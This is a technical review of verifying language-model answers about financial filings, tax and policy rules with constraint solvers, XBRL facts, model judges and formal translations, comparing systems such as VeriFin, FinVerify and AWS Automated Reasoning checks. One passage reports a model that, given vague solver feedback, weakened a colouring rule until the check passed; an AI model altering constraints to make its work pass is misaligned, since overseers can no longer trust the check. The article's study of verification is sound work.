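Evidence attached to an answer doesn't show whether the model's final figure follows from its inputs, even when every input comes from a filing. In *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026), ten small open models had to support each figure from an SEC filing with a page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the number. Between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value and still passed every automatic check. When the models answered without retries or extended reasoning, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, and 30% came from another period or column of the right line.

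VeriFin, a system that Hall and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether a model's final answer, the filed facts and an independently sourced formula can all be true at once.

### Where the facts and the formula come from

A language model first reads the question and the retrieved passages and proposes a plan. For the Apple question, the plan would be to calculate total operating expenses for fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars, from research and development costs and selling, general and administrative costs.

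The rest of the system matches each input in this proposed plan to an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit, and takes the value from that fact. If the language model had copied 31,370 from the 2024 column, the system would replace it with the filed value, 34,550. If the filing has no fact for the right period and unit, VeriFin abstains.

The formula comes from the first of these four sources that supplies one:

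1. An operation stated in the question.
2. The filing's calculation links, which list the concepts that make up each total and whether to add or subtract them.
3. A registry of 59 metrics, which Hall and colleagues compiled from CFA Institute materials, accounting taxonomies and the definitions in FinanceBench questions.
4. A definition in the text of the filing.

The Apple question doesn't state an operation, so the filing's links define the total as the sum of the two costs. An answer of 283,111, which includes the cost of sales, would fail. If the question had asked for operating expenses plus the cost of sales, that wording would override the links and 283,111 would pass.

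The calculation links cover only simple totals within one period, as XBRL International notes in its guide to the newer version of these rules. To check the growth of Apple's expenses from 2024 to 2025, VeriFin would therefore need a formula from the question or the registry. If no source gives a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin abstains.

### The Apple total in Z3

The solver receives four conditions, with amounts in millions of dollars:

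$$(x_1 = 34{,}550) \wedge (x_2 = 27{,}601) \wedge (\hat{v} = x_1 + x_2) \wedge (|\hat{v} - v_c| \le \tau)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the expected total, $v_c$ is the candidate answer, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\wedge$ means "and". We set $\tau$ to half a unit in the last digit reported in the filing. Apple reports in millions, so $\tau$ is 0.5 million. For a percentage with one decimal place, it would be 0.05 percentage points.

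A candidate of 62,151 can satisfy all four conditions, so the verdict is "Verified". A candidate of 57,467 is 4,684 below the expected total, so the verdict is "Violated". The third verdict, "Abstain", applies when a fact or formula is missing or, rarely, when the solver can't determine whether the conditions can all hold.

A developer could write the failing case in Python like this:

```
from z3 import *
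rd, sga, total = Reals("rd sga total")
s = Solver()
s.assert_and_track(rd == 34550, "filed_rd")
s.assert_and_track(sga == 27601, "filed_sga")
s.assert_and_track(total == rd + sga, "formula")
s.assert_and_track(And(total - 57467 <= 0.5,
                       57467 - total <= 0.5), "answer")
print(s.check())        # unsat
print(s.unsat_core())   # the conflicting labels
```

"Unsat" is short for unsatisfiable, meaning that the conditions can't all hold. The last line prints the unsat core, a set of conditions that conflict with one another. Bjørner (2025) explains in *Programming Z3* that the core consists of labels the developer attached to the conditions, such as "filed_rd" above.

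For a single sum, the core can't pinpoint the source of an error, although Hall and colleagues write that it does. Any three of Apple's four conditions can hold together. If the filed selling costs are dropped, for example, a value of 22,917 in their place would make the total 57,467. The core therefore has to contain all four labels.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 put Texas Instruments' current assets at $8,946 million, while the five filed components add up to $13,750 million. The solver's unsatisfiable core contained all seven conditions (the five values, the formula and the answer), so it didn't narrow down the error. The size of the gap was more useful, because $4,804 million is exactly the company's inventory, which Claude had left out.

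For a sum like this, ordinary code that adds the values and compares the totals would give the same result as Z3. A solver is more useful when some values are unknown or a rule has many conditions, as loan agreements and tax rules often do.

### Rounded answers

Read literally, VeriFin's tolerance also rejects "$62.2 billion". That answer is correctly rounded, but it is 49 million away from the total.

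XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) instead treats each rounded figure as a range. "$62.2 billion" means anything from 62,150 to 62,250 million. Apple's two costs, each rounded to the nearest million, add up to between 62,150 and 62,152 million. The ranges overlap, so the answer passes, while 57,467 million still fails.

This rule can accept a wrongly rounded answer when the ranges meet only at an endpoint. "$62.1 billion" covers 62,050 to 62,150 million, which shares a single point with the range for the sum. The standard counts that as an overlap, so this answer passes too. A developer can prevent this by requiring the ranges to share more than one point.

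Ranges also account for rounding in the filings. Suppose a company has two costs of $10.4 million each. In a statement rounded to millions, each cost appears as 10, but the total of 20.8 appears as 21. A fixed tolerance of $0.5 million would reject this correct total because it differs from the sum of the rounded costs by $1 million, but a check using ranges would accept it.

Guan and colleagues use a relative tolerance of one ten-thousandth of the larger figure in their own solver check. For Apple this is about $6.2 million, so an answer of $62,155 million would pass, but "$62.2 billion" would still fail.

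### No wrong answers accepted in 18 settings

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Fin-o1-8B, a model specialised in finance. Each model answered three sets of questions:

- XBRLFiling, a new benchmark of 600 questions about totals in the annual reports of 28 American companies. It covers 15 metrics, such as operating expenses, current assets and operating cash flow.
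- 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench.
- 403 questions from TAT-DQA, a benchmark about tables and text in financial reports.

In all 18 combinations of model and question set, VeriFin accepted no answer that the team knew to be wrong, so its observed precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) was 100%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers VeriFin accepted.

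On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers from Qwen2.5-7B and ten from Llama-3.1-8B, and all were correct. If its true precision is $p$, the chance that $n$ accepted answers are all correct is $p^n$. The lower limit of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 2.5%. For ten answers, $p^{10} = 0.025$ gives a lower limit of 69.2%, so a check that wrongly accepted about three in ten of the answers it passed could still have produced this perfect score. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, with 560 accepted answers, the lower limit is 99.3%.

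The 3,025 accepted answers across all settings aren't independent tests, because the six models answered the same questions. If VeriFin had the wrong formula for one question, it could misjudge all six models' answers to it.

This design should produce few false accepts. If VeriFin uses the wrong fact, its expected total will be wrong, and a wrong answer will pass only if it falls within half a million dollars of that total, which will rarely happen when the two mistakes are unrelated. A false accept is more likely when the answering model and the planning model make the same mistake. For example, if the wording of a question wrongly leads both to use fiscal 2024, both will arrive at 57,467. When the mistake isn't shared, a wrong fact or formula in VeriFin will usually make it reject a right answer.

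### Compared with a model judge

A simpler check is a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is right. Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with such a judge and with two earlier methods, FinDVer and VerifierFC. FinDVer has Claude Haiku 4.5 reason about retrieved passages before giving a verdict. VerifierFC generates ten chains of reasoning with GPT-4o-mini and uses a trained ranking model to choose one.

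These are the results for Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling. Some of the counts follow from the published percentages.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 368 | 232 | 39% |
| Model judge | 166 | 87 | 34% |
| VerifierFC | 77 | 27 | 26% |
| FinDVer | about 260 | 34 | 12% |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 | 0% |

The judge accepted 45% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Someone relying on it would have rejected more than half of the right answers and still received wrong figures about a third of the time.

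With GPT-5.5's answers to the other two question sets, the judge made the opposite error and accepted wrong answers. It accepted 66 of the 67 FinanceBench answers, including nine wrong ones, and nearly all of the TAT-DQA answers, including 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers, but it also accepted fewer right ones than the judge did, with 34 compared with 57 on FinanceBench and 282 compared with about 370 on TAT-DQA.

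Hall and colleagues don't name the model they used as the judge, so it is hard to know whether a stronger model would do better. Guan and colleagues used the same judging prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5 to check Haiku's own answers to the 600 filing questions. It accepted only four of 96 wrong answers but rejected 247 of 501 right ones.

The judge was given an excerpt with the total blanked out, so it had to calculate the figure rather than look for a match. This may explain some of those rejections. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their system had access to the full filing and that a judge with the same evidence would be a fairer comparison.

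### Checking a model that is nearly always right

GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 filing questions correctly. VeriFin accepted 560 of the answers and rejected 40. By subtraction, three of the rejected answers were wrong and 37 were right.

Accepting every answer without a check would have been right 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for VeriFin's verdicts. The check removed the last three errors, but only about one in 13 of the answers it rejected was actually wrong.

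VeriFin did not perform worse on GPT-5.5 than on weaker models. It rejected about 6% of GPT-5.5's right answers, compared with 9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 17% of Qwen3-30B's. The difference is that GPT-5.5 made so few errors. If a share $e$ of all answers is wrong, and the check catches a share $c$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $f$ of the right ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

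$$\frac{ce}{ce + f(1-e)}$$

For GPT-5.5, $e$ is 0.5%, $c$ is 100% and $f$ is 6.2%, so only 7.5% of rejections are real errors. VeriFin could reject only three of the 597 right answers if half of its rejections were to be real errors. As models improve, a check therefore has to reject fewer right answers to keep the same share of its rejections correct.

A later study, *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), found the same pattern in loan agreements. A small language model translated the agreements into formulas, and a solver used them to check answers about whether borrowers met their lenders' conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of the 2,527 questions correctly. The check caught 95.6% of the model's errors but also flagged 5.7% of its right answers, which amounts to roughly 70 real errors and 140 false alarms.

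False alarms fell sharply when Hall and Eiers used only formulas on which two separately trained translators agreed. The check then flagged at most 0.8% of right answers and still caught at least 94.4% of the errors. These formulas covered 89% of the questions, leaving the rest for a person. The solver was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from more reliable formulas.

Whether catching three errors justifies looking into 37 right answers depends on what a wrong figure would cost.

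### Right answers that fail and questions without a verdict

Some false rejects in VeriFin came from choosing the wrong period. In another case, the check used the net value of property, plant and equipment as the gross value. The net value already has depreciation subtracted, so adjusting for it again made the expected value wrong.

Inconsistent signs also caused trouble. Apple's cash flow statement, for example, shows share repurchases of 90,711 in brackets because the money left the company, but XBRL usually records payments as positive numbers. A check that mixes the two conventions will reject a correct total.

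VeriFin can also confuse similar concepts. A filing may report both a group's total profit and the part that belongs to the parent company's shareholders. If VeriFin picks the wrong one, the mistake appears only when the solver finds a conflict with the answer. Hall and colleagues also mention differences between the marking and the check in what counts as correct, but they don't say how many false rejects these explain.

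Abstentions were rare on XBRLFiling and common elsewhere. These are VeriFin's results for GPT-5.5:

| Question set | Questions | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | No verdict | Lower limit for precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 99.3% |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 20 | 89.7% |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 80 | 98.7% |

Coverage, the share of questions that receive a verdict, ranged across the six models from 97% to 100% on XBRLFiling, 49% to 82% on FinanceBench and 62% to 80% on TAT-DQA. VeriFin abstained on some questions because the answering model hadn't produced a usable number, and on others because VeriFin itself couldn't establish a formula or find the evidence. Often the necessary values were in the source, but VeriFin couldn't connect them to the concept in the question.

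This limits the check on the kind of question a strong model is most likely to get wrong. GPT-5.5 made only three errors on the 600 filing questions but about ten on the 67 FinanceBench questions, many of which require a definition or some interpretation. VeriFin rejected about half of those ten wrong answers and gave no verdict on most or all of the others. It accepted none of them, but someone would have had to work out the missing answers by hand.

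### How independent the check is

VeriFin's inputs and formulas come from outside the answer, but a language model still interprets the question. If it reads "fiscal 2025" as the calendar year or chooses the wrong metric, the solver will check the wrong problem. Once a concept and period are chosen, the filing can supply the right value, but it can't show whether they are the ones the person meant.

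The 600-question benchmark is also close to a best case for VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same kind of calculation links that VeriFin uses to find formulas, so every question has a formula in the filing, with tagged components. This makes the formula much easier to find, though it doesn't leak the answer. The easier search probably helps explain why coverage is so much higher than on the other two sets.

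The FinanceBench test has a similar weakness, because 19 of the registry's 59 metric entries are specific to that benchmark. Those 19 contain definitions rather than values, so VeriFin still had to find the numbers. But a firm with new kinds of questions would have no such entries until somebody wrote them. For TAT-DQA, the team kept only questions with a matching SEC filing and usable XBRL data, so the results don't apply to private companies or scanned accounts.

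Guan and colleagues provide a partial outside test. They took Claude Haiku 4.5's saved answers and the correctness labels from the VeriFin study, but downloaded the filings themselves and wrote their own check, FinVerify. On the 600 filing questions, it recalculated the totals directly, without Z3. Both studies count 501 of the answers as right:

| Check | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | No verdict |
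|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriFin | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| FinVerify | 484 | 17 | 1 | 94 | 4 |
| Model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 254 | 247 | 4 | 92 | 3 |

FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and 29 more right answers than VeriFin. The two programs were written separately but reached similar results, which suggests that filed facts and calculation links matter more than the solver. However, FinVerify could also compare an answer with the filed total that the question had blanked out, which made checking easier. The rerun also doesn't remove the benchmark's bias, since both checks rely on calculation links.

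On the FinanceBench questions, FinVerify accepted four answers that were labelled wrong, but those labels may be mistaken. One answer was 20.0 where the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion", and another was −3.0 where the reference answer was a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. If answers like these are right, VeriFin was too strict in not accepting them. With only 67 questions, a few disputed labels can noticeably change the precision of either check.

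The results were much weaker without filed facts. On 600 FinQA questions, where FinVerify had only a passage and a table, it accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected 25. The check raised precision from 83.9% to 89.0%. On 600 TAT-QA questions, it accepted 43 wrong answers and rejected only four. The check had only the model's own excerpt, which provided little independent evidence that the model had chosen the wrong row.

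The choice of source seems to be the main problem for AI agents too. Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from agents doing financial analysis. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, but the gap is large enough that some misclassifications wouldn't change the conclusion.

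### Returning the rejection to the model

Once VeriFin has rejected an answer, the language model can try again. Hall and colleagues compared a general request to revise the answer with a message that included the filed values, the formula and the direction of the error. For Apple, such a message might give the two costs and say that 57,467 is too low. They counted a wrong answer as recovered if the revised figure was right and passed the check:

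| Model and question set | One general retry | One retry with details | Up to three retries with details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B, XBRLFiling | 6.5% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, FinanceBench | 0.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Fin-o1-8B, XBRLFiling | 26.1% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| Fin-o1-8B, FinanceBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, XBRLFiling | 23.1% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, FinanceBench | 0.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

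Each column uses a separately scored set of saved errors, and one set may have been easier than another, which could contribute to the large difference between columns. An earlier abstract by Hall and colleagues said the solver's feedback improves repair, but the fuller version calls the figures descriptive and doesn't treat the differences as effects of the feedback.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives better evidence from a controlled experiment, though it concerns software requirements rather than finance. The experiment varied only the message after a rejection. Final accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback, 58.5% with a general rejection, 80.0% when the message named the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also included a concrete counterexample from Z3.

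Detailed feedback doesn't always help. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) tested models that write mathematical proofs and found no clear advantage to repairing a failed proof over starting again. The repair prompts, which included the earlier attempts, also averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh start.

Financial totals are probably better suited to repair, because the message can contain everything needed to calculate the right figure. But VeriFin has already calculated 62,151 by then, so the application could show that figure to an analyst alongside the rejected answer without calling the language model again.

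Vague feedback from a solver can lead a model to change the wrong thing. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a model that was writing rules for colouring a map. When the feedback showed only that no solution existed, the model weakened the colouring rule until the solver found one. When the feedback identified the colouring rule as the conflict, the model had better grounds to conclude that the problem had no solution. In a financial check, the model should be able to revise its answer but never the filed values or the formula.

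Retrying also won't fix errors that the check doesn't detect. In Nandula's study, a retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong values that passed.

False rejects are a greater risk, and the repair figures leave them out because they cover only answers that were wrong to begin with. If VeriFin sent all 40 of its rejected answers back to GPT-5.5 to be changed, 37 of them would already be right. For example, if the check had used Apple's 2024 costs by mistake, it would reject the correct answer of 62,151, and a model that followed the feedback would change it to 57,467, which would pass. Before turning on automatic retries, a developer should therefore also test them on falsely rejected answers and count how many the model changes.

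## Turning accounting, regulatory and tax rules into formal checks

VeriFin can take the formula for Apple's total from the filing, but many financial decisions depend on rules written in prose, such as those that determine who qualifies for a mortgage or how much a household can deduct from its taxable income. These rules have conditions and exceptions that must be translated into logic before a solver can apply them. Language models can now do much of that translation.

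### One rule in two notations

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. In prose, the rule is that free cash flow equals operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, give the same rule in SMT-LIB, a standard language for constraint solvers:

```
(= freeCashFlow (- operatingCashFlow capitalExpenditures))
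```

Free cash flow equals operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A solver can take this rule as `(= fcf (- ocf capex))`, where each operator comes before the values it applies to. If a company has operating cash flow of $500 million and capital expenditure of $120 million, the solver accepts $380 million as the free cash flow and rejects $410 million.

Mixed sign conventions cause errors here, as they did in VeriFin. If a program enters capital expenditure as −120, it gets a free cash flow of 620. The description of each variable therefore has to specify whether it is positive or negative.

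Conditions use the symbol `=>`, which means "if ... then". For example, a park might charge 75% of its regular admission fee in the low season:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The park rule comes from a paper on Automated Reasoning checks, a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give fuller results in a revised paper with the same title.

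The service translates each policy document once. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. If a rule has faulty syntax, the model receives the error message and tries again. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy. A person can review the rules in plain English. Fixed templates produce this English from the logic so that no language model can distort the rules.

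The service then checks each answer against the policy. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into a conclusion and premises, such as "the visitor is a senior". A solver checks whether the translations have the same meaning, and by default all three must match. The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules. "Valid" means that the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, "invalid" that it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" that it could be true or false depending on facts missing from the premises.

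In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Regular admission is $50, which drops to $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, which brings the price to $32.50. A 10% tax raises it to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the senior has.

But visitors can also pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, so the fee rises to $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee, leaving $23.125. The total with tax is $35.34, so the senior can get in. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

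An and colleagues tested the service on 377 right and 186 wrong answers about policy documents. They ran each check three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the translated policies before the test. The table compares the service with model judges and with LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

| Check | Right answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Soundness | Precision |
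|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not false accepts, so a check that rejected everything would score 100%. Precision matters more to someone who receives an accepted answer, and about one in 18 of the answers the service accepted was wrong. The service accepted only 14.9% of the right answers, which An and colleagues call its recall.

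AWS advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy for the service. In this test, its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of answers it classified correctly, was 42.4% because it rejected so many right answers.

The service let through fewer wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, largely because it accepted few answers overall. The difference in their precision is small enough to be due to chance. An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries, where wrongly approving an answer does more harm than referring it to a person. The service also returns the rules behind each verdict, which a reviewer can inspect.

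A chatbot can use this feedback to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three revisions. The service that gave the feedback also judged the revisions, so the increase doesn't show how many of the new answers were right.

### Formal rules without a solver

VERAFI, another system from AWS, uses the same method to produce more than 80 rules about accounting, SEC requirements and calculations. Akinfaderin and Subramanian put these rules in the language model's prompt as guidance instead of having a solver test answers against them, so whether and how the rules are applied depends on the model. They write that the prompt contains both the formal and the plain-English versions of the rules, but their published prompt template inserts only the plain-English ones.

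The template also instructs the model to check its calculations internally and not to mention the details, so a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model applied any rule.

With document search alone, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.4% for factual correctness. The score rose to 90.4% when the model worked as an agent with a calculator, Python and web search, and to 94.7% when it also had the rules. The paper's headline improvement of 81% compares this full system with document search alone. Document search found relevant passages for only about two-thirds of the questions, so web search may explain much of the gain.

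The rules themselves added 4.3 points. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't give the number of questions, but all their recall and hit-rate scores for document search are multiples of 1/21. For example, 66.7% is 14/21 and 38.1% is 8/21. That suggests about 21 questions, so 4.3 points would be about one answer. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the answers, so one generous or harsh mark could account for the difference.

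Rules in a prompt may still help a model choose the right definition. One of VERAFI's rules defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets, which excludes using the year-end figure. Another only identifies SEC filings as the most authoritative source of data, so it doesn't test any number. To turn the free cash flow rule into a check, the application would have to pass the rule and the answer's figures to a solver.

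### Exact checks for fields, similarity for prose

Most financial reports also contain sentences that no formula covers. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) use different checks for different kinds of content. They tested their system on damage reports for medical devices, not on financial documents.

Before the language model writes anything, a logical check tests whether it has enough information. A damage report needs either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the system doesn't call the model. A bank could use the same design to stop a model from drafting a credit report without the borrower's accounts.

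After the model writes the report, software compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. It accepts 03.11.2024 as a match for 2024-11-03 but flags an identifier that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For free text, it measures how similar each statement is to the source.

In 100 test runs per component, the first check caught every missing required item. The later checks caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers, but only 72% of invented statements and 65% of missing statements. Similarity is a weak test of financial prose, because "costs rose by 8%" and "costs fell by 8%" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

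One expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. The system cut the time needed to produce a report by 30%, although final review took twice as long. Sigloch and Benzmüller leave tests in finance to future work.

### Calculating tax with logic programs

Tax is a clearer test because each case has a known answer in dollars. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced a set of cases based on the US tax code, with hand translations into Prolog. In Prolog, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. The question "How much tax does Alice have to pay in 2017?" becomes `tax(alice,2017,Amount)`.

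*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three methods on 100 of these cases. The model either calculated the tax itself, translated both the law and the case into Prolog, or translated only the case. With the last method, it received a hand-translated version of the law and five similar worked cases. A program that failed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as no answer.

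They also estimated what a company would pay per case if it covered its customers' losses. An overpayment costs the company the full amount overpaid. An underpayment costs it 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. An unanswered case costs it $270, the average American's cost of filing a return.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Cost per case |
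|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o3 | Alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| | Translates law and case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| | Translates case only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| | Translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| | Translates case only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

When GPT-5 also had to translate the law, it got fewer cases right than it did alone. The cost still fell, because a program that fails costs $270 while a wrong answer can cost thousands. The hand-translated law and worked cases raised GPT-5's score to 86, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

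These costs are useful for comparing methods but not for setting a price. The formula assigns no cost to a $4,000 underpayment, although the taxpayer would still owe the money. It also leaves out the cost of translating the law by hand.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 26 American tax forms into Lean, a language for programs and proofs, with a separate function for each calculated box. One function applies the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers in 2025, that limit is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A household with an income of $550,000 can therefore deduct up to $25,000.

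The team ran the program on sample returns with a known value for every box. If a box was wrong, the model rewrote only the function for that box. The team compared this method with general debugging, in which the model received the program's results and revised it without being directed to a particular box. These are the percentages of separate test returns for 2025 that were entirely correct:

| Model | Alone | Alone with web search | First translation | Box-by-box repair | General debugging |
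|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 | 38.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5 | 95.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-6 gained most of its accuracy from the first translation, before any repairs. General debugging worked better than box-by-box repair for both Claude models, but worse for GPT-5.5.

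Han and colleagues report using 51 test returns, but their percentages seem inconsistent with that number. The scores for models working alone are all multiples of 1/50, and those for programs are all multiples of 1/40, so the two groups may have been tested on different returns. The gap between 66% for a model alone and 100% for a program is probably too large to be explained entirely by this difference. Still, 40 correct returns out of 40 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 91%.

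### When the translation is wrong

A solver can prove that an answer follows from the formal rules, but not that those rules mean the same as the original document. If a model translated the limit on the state and local tax deduction as a flat $40,000, a $40,000 deduction would pass with a valid proof for the household with an income of $550,000, even though that deduction is $15,000 too high.

A mistranslated rule affects every case that depends on it, whereas a misread figure may spoil only one answer. When GPT-5.5 translated the 2024 tax forms, its program calculated 91.4% of the boxes correctly after box-by-box repair, but only 35.3% of the returns were entirely correct. The main cause was an error in the refund function.

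Software can easily detect faulty syntax in a formula, but checking the formula's meaning is much harder. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, describes this as an open challenge.

One way to check whether a formula matches a written rule is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and have a solver compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The formulas initially agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the set of rules. With the paper's repair method, agreement rose to between 79% and 95%.

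The two formulas can match even when both mistranslate the rule. If the first formula omits the reduction for high incomes, the English version will omit it too, and so will the second formula. A separate language model judged that about 16% of the rules with matching formulas had still changed in meaning, although Amrollahi and colleagues warn that its judgements are unreliable on legal text. The rules that attempted repairs did not fix included exceptions and limits that depend on another quantity, both of which are common in tax law and loan agreements.

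Even a correct translation can support a misleading answer. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people often infer more from a sentence than its logical content. If a borrower has met all the conditions of a loan, the statement "the borrower met some of the conditions" follows logically, but most readers would conclude from it that the borrower had failed to meet at least one. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misreadings, since the models tend to make the same inferences as people.

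### Repeated translation, human approval and test cases

Developers can reduce translation errors by having several models translate the same text and accepting only what they agree on. In the policy test, Amazon's service accepted 317 right and 27 wrong answers with a single translation, and 169 right and 10 wrong answers when three translations had to agree. Precision rose from 92.2% to 94.4%, but the number of right answers accepted fell by nearly half. Making three language-model calls also costs more, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

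In the tax cases, Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if two attempts by the same model agreed. When GPT-4.1 used the hand-translated law, this reduced its wrong answers from eight to five and the cost per case from $248 to $40. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from nine to six, but the cost rose from $16 to $29. The $13.50 increase is exactly the cost of five more unanswered cases, so the errors that the extra attempt removed had cost nothing under the formula. (The paper's discussion credits the lower figure to two agreeing attempts, but its results give that figure for one.)

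Agreement among models can't resolve an ambiguous rule, because they may all misread it the same way. The people responsible for the policy have to decide what it means. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into formal rules. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still travelled can claim. The first translation also missed some exceptions. One rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. The solver found the conflict when it checked an answer about denied boarding.

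Reviewing the policy took several hours. Afterwards, the number of right answers the service accepted rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and the number of wrong answers it accepted fell from two to zero out of 18. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because 20 acceptances, all correct, are compatible with a true precision as low as 83%, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while correcting the policy.

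Longer documents are harder to review carefully. Amazon's translation of a 274-page document contained 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Some rules also can't be made precise unless someone decides what they require. AWS warns that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions, so a requirement that a borrower have "adequate" reserves would need a numerical threshold or a person's judgement.

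Test cases let reviewers concentrate on what the rules do. A solver can generate scenarios from the formal policy, and a person can compare each result with the original document. But a test reveals an error only if it reaches the faulty part of a rule. For example, if every sample household earned less than $500,000, a program without the reduction for high incomes would pass. The sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs reached 93.3% of the boxes on the 2025 forms but only 44% of the alternative paths through the calculations. The final test returns reached 73% of those paths.

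Formal proofs can check code on every possible input if there is a trusted version to compare it with. Han and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 50 randomly chosen functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. The agent proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Claude's function was wrong in six of those cases. In the seventh, the reference was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

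Tests matter more when software corrects rules automatically to pass them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that works out the changes a policy needs to pass a customer's tests. If an employee enters the wrong expected answer, the software may change a correct rule to match it, so someone should compare each changed rule with the original document before the new policy goes into use.

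## Checking whole financial statements with fixed rules and model reviewers

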